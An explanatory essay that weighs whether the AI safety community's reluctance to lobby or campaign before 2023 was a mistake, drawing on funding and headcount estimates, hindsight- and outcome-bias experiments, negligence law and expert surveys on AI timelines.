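# Was the AI Safety Community's Political Restraint Before 2023 a Mistake? Judging It by What Was Knowable Then

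## What did the AI safety community hold back from before 2023?

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. Between 2014 and 2022 most of its members did technical research, and a minority studied how companies and governments should handle the technology. Few lobbied legislators, ran public campaigns or drafted bills. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, leading figures began publicly calling on governments to act, and people inside and outside the community started asking why it had done so little political work sooner.

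### A field of dozens, then hundreds

In 2014 two institutions did almost all of the work on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to humanity's long-run future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, worked on the mathematics of safe machine intelligence. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The whole field spent about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had an explicit safety programme. These figures leave out people working on near-term AI policy, and the share for industry rests on guesses about how researchers divided their time, but the order of magnitude is probably right. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile by the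 career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that around $50 million went to work on the worst AI risks in 2020, compared with billions for making AI more capable.

Headcounts are even rougher. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, collected other people's estimates of about 30 researchers in 2017, about 50 doing technical work full-time in 2020, and fewer than 100 in 2021. McAleese's own estimate for 2022 was much higher, at roughly 300 technical researchers and 100 others, perhaps because the field had grown and perhaps because McAleese included more organisations. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI*, also estimated about 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and three quarters of them in technical work. One reader who went through McAleese's list thought the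 number of non-technical researchers was closer to 55 than 100, because several of the organisations employed few or no researchers on the subject. On either number, probably a few dozen people were employed to think about policy for most of the period.

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, a problem they call alignment. MIRI approached it through theory and put little emphasis on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that later produced ChatGPT. AI Impacts reported that MIRI was the largest research group in the field at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper, turned attention to faults that researchers could study in ordinary machine-learning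 systems, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it was never told to avoid breaking things.

Governance researchers asked what would stop two companies or countries from skimping on safety if they were racing to build a powerful system. They also asked who might misuse the technology and what sort of agreement rivals could keep. Budgets for this work grew by only about 20% in 2016, while the field as a whole doubled.

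### What members did, and what they left alone

In the debate over this period, "restraint" means holding back from lobbying, mass campaigning and concrete policy proposals. Members of the community still spoke in public, and Bostrom alone gave about 50 media interviews and appearances in 2018. But they mostly explained the risk or asked other researchers to work on it, and seldom made demands of legislatures.

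The open letter of January 2015, for example, made no request to any government. It came out of a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates the letter to 11 January and counts over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. The text, published on FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial" and lists law among the disciplines that should contribute to it.

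Two years later FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) go further than the letter. Under them, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves must be under "strict safety and control measures". But the principles were voluntary. They name no regulator or penalty, and the one on relations with policymakers recommends only a "constructive and healthy exchange".

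In an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at FHI, said that there was still a gap between the principles and any step a person could take, and that on policy for very advanced AI "we don't yet have anything super actionable". Brundage outlined one idea, which was to give developers access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they submitted to safety monitoring, but called it an illustration and "not a fully worked out example". The community's restraint was partly a choice not to push proposals and partly a lack of proposals.

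Oxford became the centre of the effort to fill that gap. Timelines Wiki records that FHI launched a Governance of AI Program in late 2017, directed by Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for the new field. By the end of 2018 the group, now called the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had five full-time researchers and had produced more than ten pieces of work. These were all scholarship rather than draft legislation, and included a report on malicious uses of AI, a study of China's AI strategy and a survey of when machine-learning researchers expected AI to outperform people.

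The community's largest early investment in policy came in January 2019, when its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. The grant averaged $11 million a year, more than the whole field had spent in 2016. Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, became CSET's director. CSET was to provide nonpartisan analysis and advice on AI and security, and to train people for policy posts.

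The clearest statement of restraint from the period is Open Philanthropy's explanation of its grant to CSET, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). In a section on risks, Open Philanthropy worried that regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might make things worse simply by drawing officials' attention to the subject. It also predicted that demands for government action would become more frequent if AI research kept up its pace, and gave that as a reason to have well-informed advisers in place. It chose to fund policy advice and leave the demands for action to others.

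The community was similarly cautious about public outreach. AI Impacts noted that there was little of it in early 2017, largely because organisations were "stepping carefully" for fear of framing the issue badly. Founding dates suggest that this caution lasted. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 45 organisations that do non-technical work and classes nine as advocacy groups. FLI and The Future Society date from 2014, and the Center for AI Safety dates from 2022. The other six, including PauseAI and ControlAI, took up advocacy in 2023 or later. The non-technical list doesn't record closures, so it could be missing an early campaign that folded.

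The community was especially reluctant to consider deliberately slowing AI down. Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who had been in the field for about a decade, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" this whole family of strategies. She agreed with another writer that there had been something close to a taboo on the topic, but added that this was one person's view of a big community and that conversations in Washington might have gone differently. In interviews conducted after 2023 for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, three interviewees also said the movement had underestimated what it could achieve with the public and with policy. The write-up adds that for a long time most members thought governance work was a dead end, though three people's memories are thin evidence for what most members thought. The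 documents from 2017 and 2019 are better evidence because the people who wrote them did not know what was coming.

There were exceptions, some of them large. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigned openly against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) credits the campaign with a pledge by leading AI companies and researchers not to build such weapons, but also says that the effort to limit them at the United Nations collapsed that year. FLI was a core member of the community, although this campaign targeted a military use of fairly simple AI, not the loss of control that worried most members. Governance researchers also had more contact with governments than the word "restraint" suggests. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence in 2018. GovAI's *About us* says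 the centre "actively advises governments" and mentions events involving the UK House of Lords and the US Congress. The community tended towards restraint, most strongly when it came to publicly demanding laws on very advanced AI.

Members of the AI safety community held back for various reasons. Some believed the AI they worried about was decades away, and some feared that clumsy political efforts would leave their cause worse off.

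### The vocabulary of forecasts

Much of the dispute depends on when people expected advanced AI to arrive. An AI timeline is a forecast of that arrival, and a useful one gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. A forecaster might put a 10% chance on arrival within ten years and a 50% chance within forty. Someone who hears only the 50% figure will think there is plenty of time, even though the 10% chance may be a reason to start preparing.

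A timeline also has to specify a level of AI, and forecasters have used several. The best-known surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which roughly means AI that can match or beat humans at nearly all work, though the exact wording differs between surveys. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system that automated most scientific research but could not cook or nurse might transform the economy and still fall short of HLMI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term, which Wiblin explained to listeners in 2017 as a system that could do most or all of the tasks humans can do.

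### From *Superintelligence* to the public statements of 2023

AI changed a great deal while the community was holding back. These are the dates that come up most often in arguments about what the community should have noticed, along with the public statements that ended its restraint.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines far more capable than people might escape human control. It brings the subject to a wide readership. |
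| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area and starts to increase its grants. |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model that can write passable paragraphs. It holds back the full version at first, citing possible misuse. |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, more than 100 times larger, which can pick up many tasks from a few written examples. |
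| November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public. |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people sign. |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it. |

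Unlike the 2015 letter, the March 2023 letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop on their own.

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. California and the European Union have AI laws in force. The US Congress is considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced systems, but none is law, the newsletter Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

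### Mistake or hindsight?

People were already arguing about the earlier years in 2023, when a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where much of the community talks, started a discussion titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*. The contributor asked why nobody had planned years in advance how to persuade the wider world. One reader saw "massive hindsight bias" in the question, since people could have prepared just as diligently for many other futures that never came. Another pointed to how few people there had been and asked what they should have dropped, and whether Matheny, for example, should have done something other than help write a national AI research plan in 2016 and then found CSET. The same reader thought any plan would have become outdated every couple of years, because nobody knew in advance what to ask of governments or which objections to answer. A third denied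 that there had been a failure, given how quickly the risk had become a respectable subject after ChatGPT.

Critics say that the AI safety community should have acted earlier. The events of 2023 do not fully explain this complaint, because Grace published a version of it in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Defenders call the complaint hindsight and say that a few dozen people planning in 2016 could not have known which year would matter. Which side is right depends on what a careful strategist of the time, such as a funder, an institute director or a career adviser, could have known about when advanced AI would come and what politics could do about it.

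## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgement of a past decision?

People judging the AI safety community's early years today know about ChatGPT and what followed it, but a strategist in 2016 did not. Psychologists have studied for fifty years how such knowledge affects judgement, and they distinguish two distortions. Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable than it was beforehand. Outcome bias makes a decision look better or worse depending on how it turned out, even when the person judging it knows exactly what the odds were.

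### A gamble at known odds

Hindsight bias and outcome bias usually occur together. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a patient who sues her doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. Another doctor, who has seen a later X-ray with an obvious growth, shows hindsight bias by testifying that the tumour was visible all along. If the jurors also think less of the first doctor simply because the patient fell ill, they add outcome bias.

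An experimenter has to fix the odds to observe outcome bias alone. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this with gambles in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Forty students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The instructions stated that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the man knew nothing the students did not. The students rated the quality of his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. Losing can't have changed the students' view of how likely he was to win, because they had been told the odds, so they marked him down for bad luck.

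Another result from the same experiment applies to restraint, which also means passing up an option. In some versions the man took the safe $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. His rating was 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. People judge a decision not to act more harshly when acting would have brought gains. The students knew what those gains would have been, whereas a critic of the AI safety community has to imagine what political action would have achieved.

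### How the past comes to look obvious

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003) reported the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence on how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

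| Possible ending | Average probability from readers who did not know the ending | Average probability from readers who believed this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The right-hand column adds up to about 170%. Each group thought the description had favoured the ending it was told, and they cannot all have been right. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, knowing the ending raised the probability people gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

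Fischhoff then told new participants to answer as if they did not know the ending. The gap barely shrank, to 9.2 points. He asked others to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the ending. Participants who knew it credited these students with 8.7 points more foresight than participants who didn't. Judging a strategist of 2016 is much like this guessing task, because the judge has to work out what somebody else could foresee.

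Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter wrote that "a signal is always crystal clear" after the event, but obscure and open to conflicting readings before it. GPT-2 now looks like such a signal, and a fair judge has to consider what else it could have meant in 2019.

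Hindsight bias is well known, but the size of the effect is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which records attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of d = 0.60. (d is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) In Brazil, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people and found no difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons, they got a small effect, d = 0.12. The other failure may come from the same project, since its summary is almost identical. Researchers have found hindsight bias with many other methods, and Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on it, so one or two failures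 don't refute it. But we shouldn't assume that every harsh verdict on the past is badly distorted.

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have seen it coming. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated memory distortion in a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

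A person can show one level of the bias without the others, such as by misremembering a forecast without claiming that the whole event was obvious. Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, asked people in Canada and the United States in mid-2020 to predict COVID-19 cases and deaths. About two months later, the participants remembered their predictions as closer to the true figures than they had been. Yet they rated the pandemic as unforeseeable and avoidable. The study began after the pandemic had started, so it has no foreseeability ratings from beforehand for comparison.

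Roese and Vohs attribute the sense of inevitability mainly to how people explain an outcome. The better a story connects an outcome to its causes, the more inevitable the outcome seems. Even a surprise can seem inevitable once people find a story that accounts for it. The AI milestones from AlphaGo to ChatGPT are very easy to connect in such a story, which can make them seem inevitable in hindsight.

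People also protect their reputations. Roese and Vohs suggest that people with some control over a bad result tend to claim that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to claim that they knew it would happen. Both motives could affect the argument over restraint, because former strategists look better if the events of 2022 and 2023 were unforeseeable, as do critics who had no part in the decisions if those events were obvious in advance.

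### Harsher verdicts on the same choice

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. When the experimenters later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, seven said it should not, though all seven had shown this bias in their ratings.

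Twenty students is a tiny sample, and each had rated both versions of every case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass scenario online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants had to answer questions about the facts correctly, including the 8% death rate, before giving a rating. The effect was large (d between 0.77 and 1.1). Among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08), so holding that view evidently did little to stop the outcome from affecting their ratings.

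Outcome bias also affects whom people trust. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In two versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back and switched to the half-red deck for the next draw. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red cards, but less sense after a red one. Yet the students trusted the classmate more after wins than after losses. When the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. In the same way, someone who forecast fast AI progress for poor reasons may now get more credit than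 someone who reasoned well and was wrong.

The experiment closest to the case of a neglected safeguard is in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). In it, 76 Stanford undergraduates considered whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter, when the river is frozen and carries no traffic. An operator could raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. Two other groups heard parallel evidence at a trial, after a barge and blocks of ice had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery.

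All the groups worked from a rule that American courts take from Judge Learned Hand. Let *P* be the probability of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the burden of preventing it. A defendant who took no precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

For instance, if an operator cost $100,000 and a flood would do $1 million of damage, the city should hire an operator whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. The verdict then depends on *P*, the chance of a flood, which jurors have to estimate as it was before the flood.

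*When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (Temple Law School, 2023) reports that 24% of the planning group, who made the choice beforehand, wanted to hire an operator, while 56.9% of the people in the trial groups, who judged it afterwards, thought the city should have hired one. The trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact percentages are shaky, but the difference is big.

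Like hiring the bridge operator, political work on AI before 2023 would have meant spending resources early to guard against a danger that might never come. But the comparison makes the critics' case look stronger than it is. An operator would have prevented the flood, whereas nobody knows whether lobbying in 2016 would have prevented anything. The flood was also the harm to be prevented, while AI has progressed quickly but has not caused the catastrophe the community feared.

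### When an outcome is fair evidence

An outcome can still be evidence about a decision, because the judge often doesn't know what the decider knew, as Baron and Hershey point out. If all anyone knows is that a space shuttle has exploded, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly. Hershey and Baron (1992) returned to when such judgements are justified in *Judgment by outcomes*. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research on judging by outcomes for failing to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz answered that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether they are wrong to do it.

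*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, turns the point into a rule for courts. An outcome is evidence to the extent that it is more likely on one side's account of events than on the other's. In terms of probability, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods:

odds of carelessness after the outcome = odds before × P(outcome if careless) / P(outcome if careful).

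Suppose that 60% of careless decisions and 40% of careful ones end badly. A judge who starts with even odds that a decision was careless should move to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance, after seeing a bad result. If the judge already knows everything the decider knew and how the decider reasoned, the result adds no evidence of carelessness and should not change the odds.

A case from the essay shows how hard this is to apply. A police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat but turned out to be unarmed. The majority of a US appeals court would not let the jury hear that the driver was unarmed, since jurors must not know more than the officer did. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide what sort of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Both positions have merit, because the same fact can help jurors work out what the officer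 saw and also bias their judgement of what the officer should have done.

The AI safety community left a good written record in its research agendas, grant explanations and interviews. Where that record shows what strategists knew and how they reasoned, later events add little to a judgement of their decisions. Later events may be more useful for assessing what strategists never wrote down or never looked into. People can also learn about the odds from outcomes when similar decisions recur, but the rise of modern AI has happened only once, so its outcome provides little evidence of this kind.

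Roese and Vohs say that people should use everything they have learned to decide what to do next, but go wrong when they project that knowledge onto someone who lacked it. A funder choosing grants in 2026 should make full use of what happened in 2023. Hindsight bias makes even this kind of learning harder. Fischhoff argues that people who underestimate how surprising the past was see little reason to change the assumptions that failed them.

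### Judging by the evidence or by the facts

An evidence-relative judgement rates a decision by the evidence the decision-maker had or could reasonably have obtained. Judgement by the facts instead rates it against the option that would have turned out best, whether or not anyone could have known.

A choice can be wrong given all the facts but right given the evidence available at the time. In a standard example from philosophy, a doctor has three drugs for a patient with a painful but minor illness. Drug A will certainly bring partial relief. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Drug A is clearly the right choice on the evidence, even though the doctor knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

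The case for judging by the facts is that people ultimately care about consequences. If advanced AI causes a catastrophe that earlier laws would have prevented, the victims won't be helped by learning that the funders of 2016 were reasonable. Bad consequences are a good reason to regret a decision and repair the damage. But luck can make a sensible decision turn out badly or a foolish one turn out well, and consequences are a poor basis for criticism because no one in the doctor's position could have followed the advice to pick the cure.

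Negligence law uses the evidence-relative standard. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* says jurors must put themselves in the defendant's position at the time and judge whether the conduct was reasonable, regardless of how it turned out. As Roese and Vohs put it, the law of many nations holds defendants to what they "could reasonably have known", so a defendant who never looked cannot plead ignorance. A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely. Under Hand's formula, a city can be negligent for not guarding against an improbable flood if the damage would be great and the precaution cheap.

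Calling restraint a "mistake" can mean either that it was poor judgement or that another course would have gone better. Only the first is a criticism of the strategists.

### What reduces the bias

Most simple remedies for hindsight bias fail. Kamin and Rachlinski list experiments in which researchers tried without success to reduce it by urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers or warning them about the bias. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in an overview also titled *Hindsight Bias*, conclude that reducing it substantially usually takes great effort. Expertise may not help either. Roese and Vohs cite a pooled analysis that found no link between expertise and the size of the bias, although an earlier, smaller one found some benefit.

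The method with the best record of reducing hindsight bias is to explain how things could have gone differently. In one experiment, doctors read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, though it did not disappear. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

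The method doesn't always work. In one of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial groups, the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways the winter could have gone. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the group without the warning, although such a small study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Some thoughts about what might have been can make the bias worse. Thinking "if she had trained harder, she would have won" gives a defeat a neat cause, which makes it seem more predictable, and "if only they had lobbied in 2016" has the same form.

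A court could in principle keep the outcome from a jury, but present-day readers already know what has happened in AI over the last few years. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision from the decision-maker's position at the time. Dated documents and a fixed set of questions make that easier to do honestly.

### Four tests for a fair verdict

A decision should be judged by the information available when it was made, so a survey from 2018 cannot count against a choice made in 2016. Available information includes what a strategist could have obtained with reasonable effort, since a funder with millions of dollars to give away can pay for a forecast. Each decision has to be judged as of its own date, because a choice that was defensible in 2015 may have been much less so in 2020.

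Records from the time are better evidence than memories of whether someone had drawn a conclusion. People's memories of their own forecasts drift towards what happened, so an interview from 2024 is weak evidence of what anyone thought in 2017. A dated memo that draws the conclusion shows that it was within reach, but not that everyone should have reached it. Among enough forecasters, somebody will have predicted almost anything, and later readers tend to remember the one who was right. The memo's reasons therefore matter more than whether its prediction came true. If no such record exists, the conclusion may still have been available, particularly in a field of a few dozen people, but it is much harder to prove that people should have reached it.

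A critic also has to name a better option that the community could have identified and carried out at the time. The planners in Duluth had such an option, with a known cost and a clear effect. On AI policy, the critic needs to say who would have done what, with which staff and money, what they would have given up to do it, and how likely it was to backfire.

A final test is whether the verdict would still hold if language models had stopped improving after GPT-2 and AI in 2026 were still a minor technology. A homeowner who buys fire insurance has not wasted the premium if the house never burns. Similarly, if strategists in 2016 ignored a real chance that advanced AI would come early, they were wrong to ignore it even in the world where it came late. The complaint that they failed to foresee ChatGPT would not apply in that world, so it depends on the outcome. So does the defenders' argument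 that restraint did no harm because the risk became a respectable subject so quickly in 2023.

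## What did expert surveys say about AI timelines, and how have they held up?

Whether strategists ignored a real chance that advanced AI would come early depends on the evidence available at the time. In 2016 the most systematic evidence came from surveys in which AI researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. These surveys are usually summarized by their median dates, which fell around the middle of the century. That summary omits the chance respondents gave to a much earlier arrival and how much their answers depended on the wording of the question.

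### The surveys a strategist could read by 2019

The dates in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came from a survey he ran with Müller, a colleague at FHI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that they wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence. People in that field wanted to build general machines and might be expected to think it could be done soon. Only 29 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Across all groups, the median reply put a 10% chance of HLMI at 2022 and a 50% chance at 2040. The most-cited authors gave medians of 2024 and 2050, so leaving out the enthusiasts moves the 50% date by ten years but the 10% date by only two.

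The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suspected that the sample had skewed the result, and in March 2016 he polled Fellows of the main American AI society, 80 of whom replied. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is a higher bar than HLMI. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, and the rest chose "more than 25 years" or "never".

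Two months later, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to reply. They also used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which machines would have to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Combining the responses, they calculated a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

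Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, returned to Müller and Bostrom's easier definition and surveyed 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics experts in early 2017. The median forecast was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the robotics experts, about two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's. Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, whose median forecast was 2039. He concluded that society might have more time to prepare for automation than the public feared.

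For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and got 164 complete replies. They avoided terms like HLMI and asked when AI systems could do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others, much as in Müller and Bostrom's sample. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks. That seems generous for 2018, so some respondents may have set a low bar for what counts as doing a task.

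| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 (AI researchers) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2035 | 2061 |
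| Walsh, 2017 (robotics experts) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2033 | 2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid human tasks, at least as well as a typical human | 2028 | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid human tasks, at least as well as a typical human | 2043 | 2068 |

### What the mid-century median leaves out

In the 10% column, a strategist reading in 2017 would have found a one-in-ten chance of HLMI by 2022, 2025 or about 2035, depending on the survey. The first two dates were less than a decade away.

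The nine-year figure from 2016 needs some care, though, because it depends on how the team combined the answers. Each respondent supplied three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The team fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's points, giving that person's probability of HLMI by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *n* people:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

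The published dates are the years in which this average reaches 10% and 50%. A minority can raise the average in the early years. For example, if one researcher in five sees a 50% chance of HLMI within nine years and the other four see a zero chance, the average for that year is 10%.

Something like this happened in 2016. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also reports the plain medians. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, and among those asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 1%. So it would be wrong to say most researchers saw a one-in-ten chance of HLMI by 2025. A strategist still had good reason to use the average, because nobody could tell which researchers were right. If a minority of them expected HLMI soon, that was a reason not to rule it out.

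The team found a much bigger discrepancy when it asked about jobs instead of tasks. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the team called full automation of labour. The 50% date was 122 years away, compared with 45 years for HLMI. These dates seem inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

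In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the same gap in later surveys and say they do not know the cause, though they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that the question about full automation came after others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through real jobs may make automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work, or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be capable. A defender of restraint could have cited the 122 years and a critic the 45, and nobody knew which wording produced better forecasts.

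Even for HLMI alone, the answers depended on how the question was framed. Half the respondents estimated when HLMI would have a given chance of existing, and the other half estimated the chance that it would exist by a given year. The first group typically said it would take 40 years to reach a 50% chance, while the second typically gave a 30% chance at 40 years. The researchers averaged the two because they could not tell which was more accurate.

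Forecasts also differed by where respondents had done their undergraduate degrees. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a person's answer. A strategist in California or Oxford who relied on conversations with American researchers could have expected HLMI much later than the survey's average date.

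One explanation for these inconsistencies is that many respondents were guessing. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares them to the people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". People without a settled view make one up on the spot, so small changes in wording can change their answers a lot. Many of the researchers worked on narrow problems such as computer vision and may never have thought about HLMI in these terms, and the survey took only about 12 minutes. But this explanation doesn't fit everyone. In 2016 about a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would come, while 39% had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

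Grace, who led the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on their methods that there seemed "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". She defends them on the grounds that every policy rests on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. The same applies to political restraint, since waiting also relied on a guess about when AI would arrive.

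### Why the 2016 median has three dates

Writers variously give the median from the 2016 survey as 2057, 2058 or 2061. All three come from the same replies.

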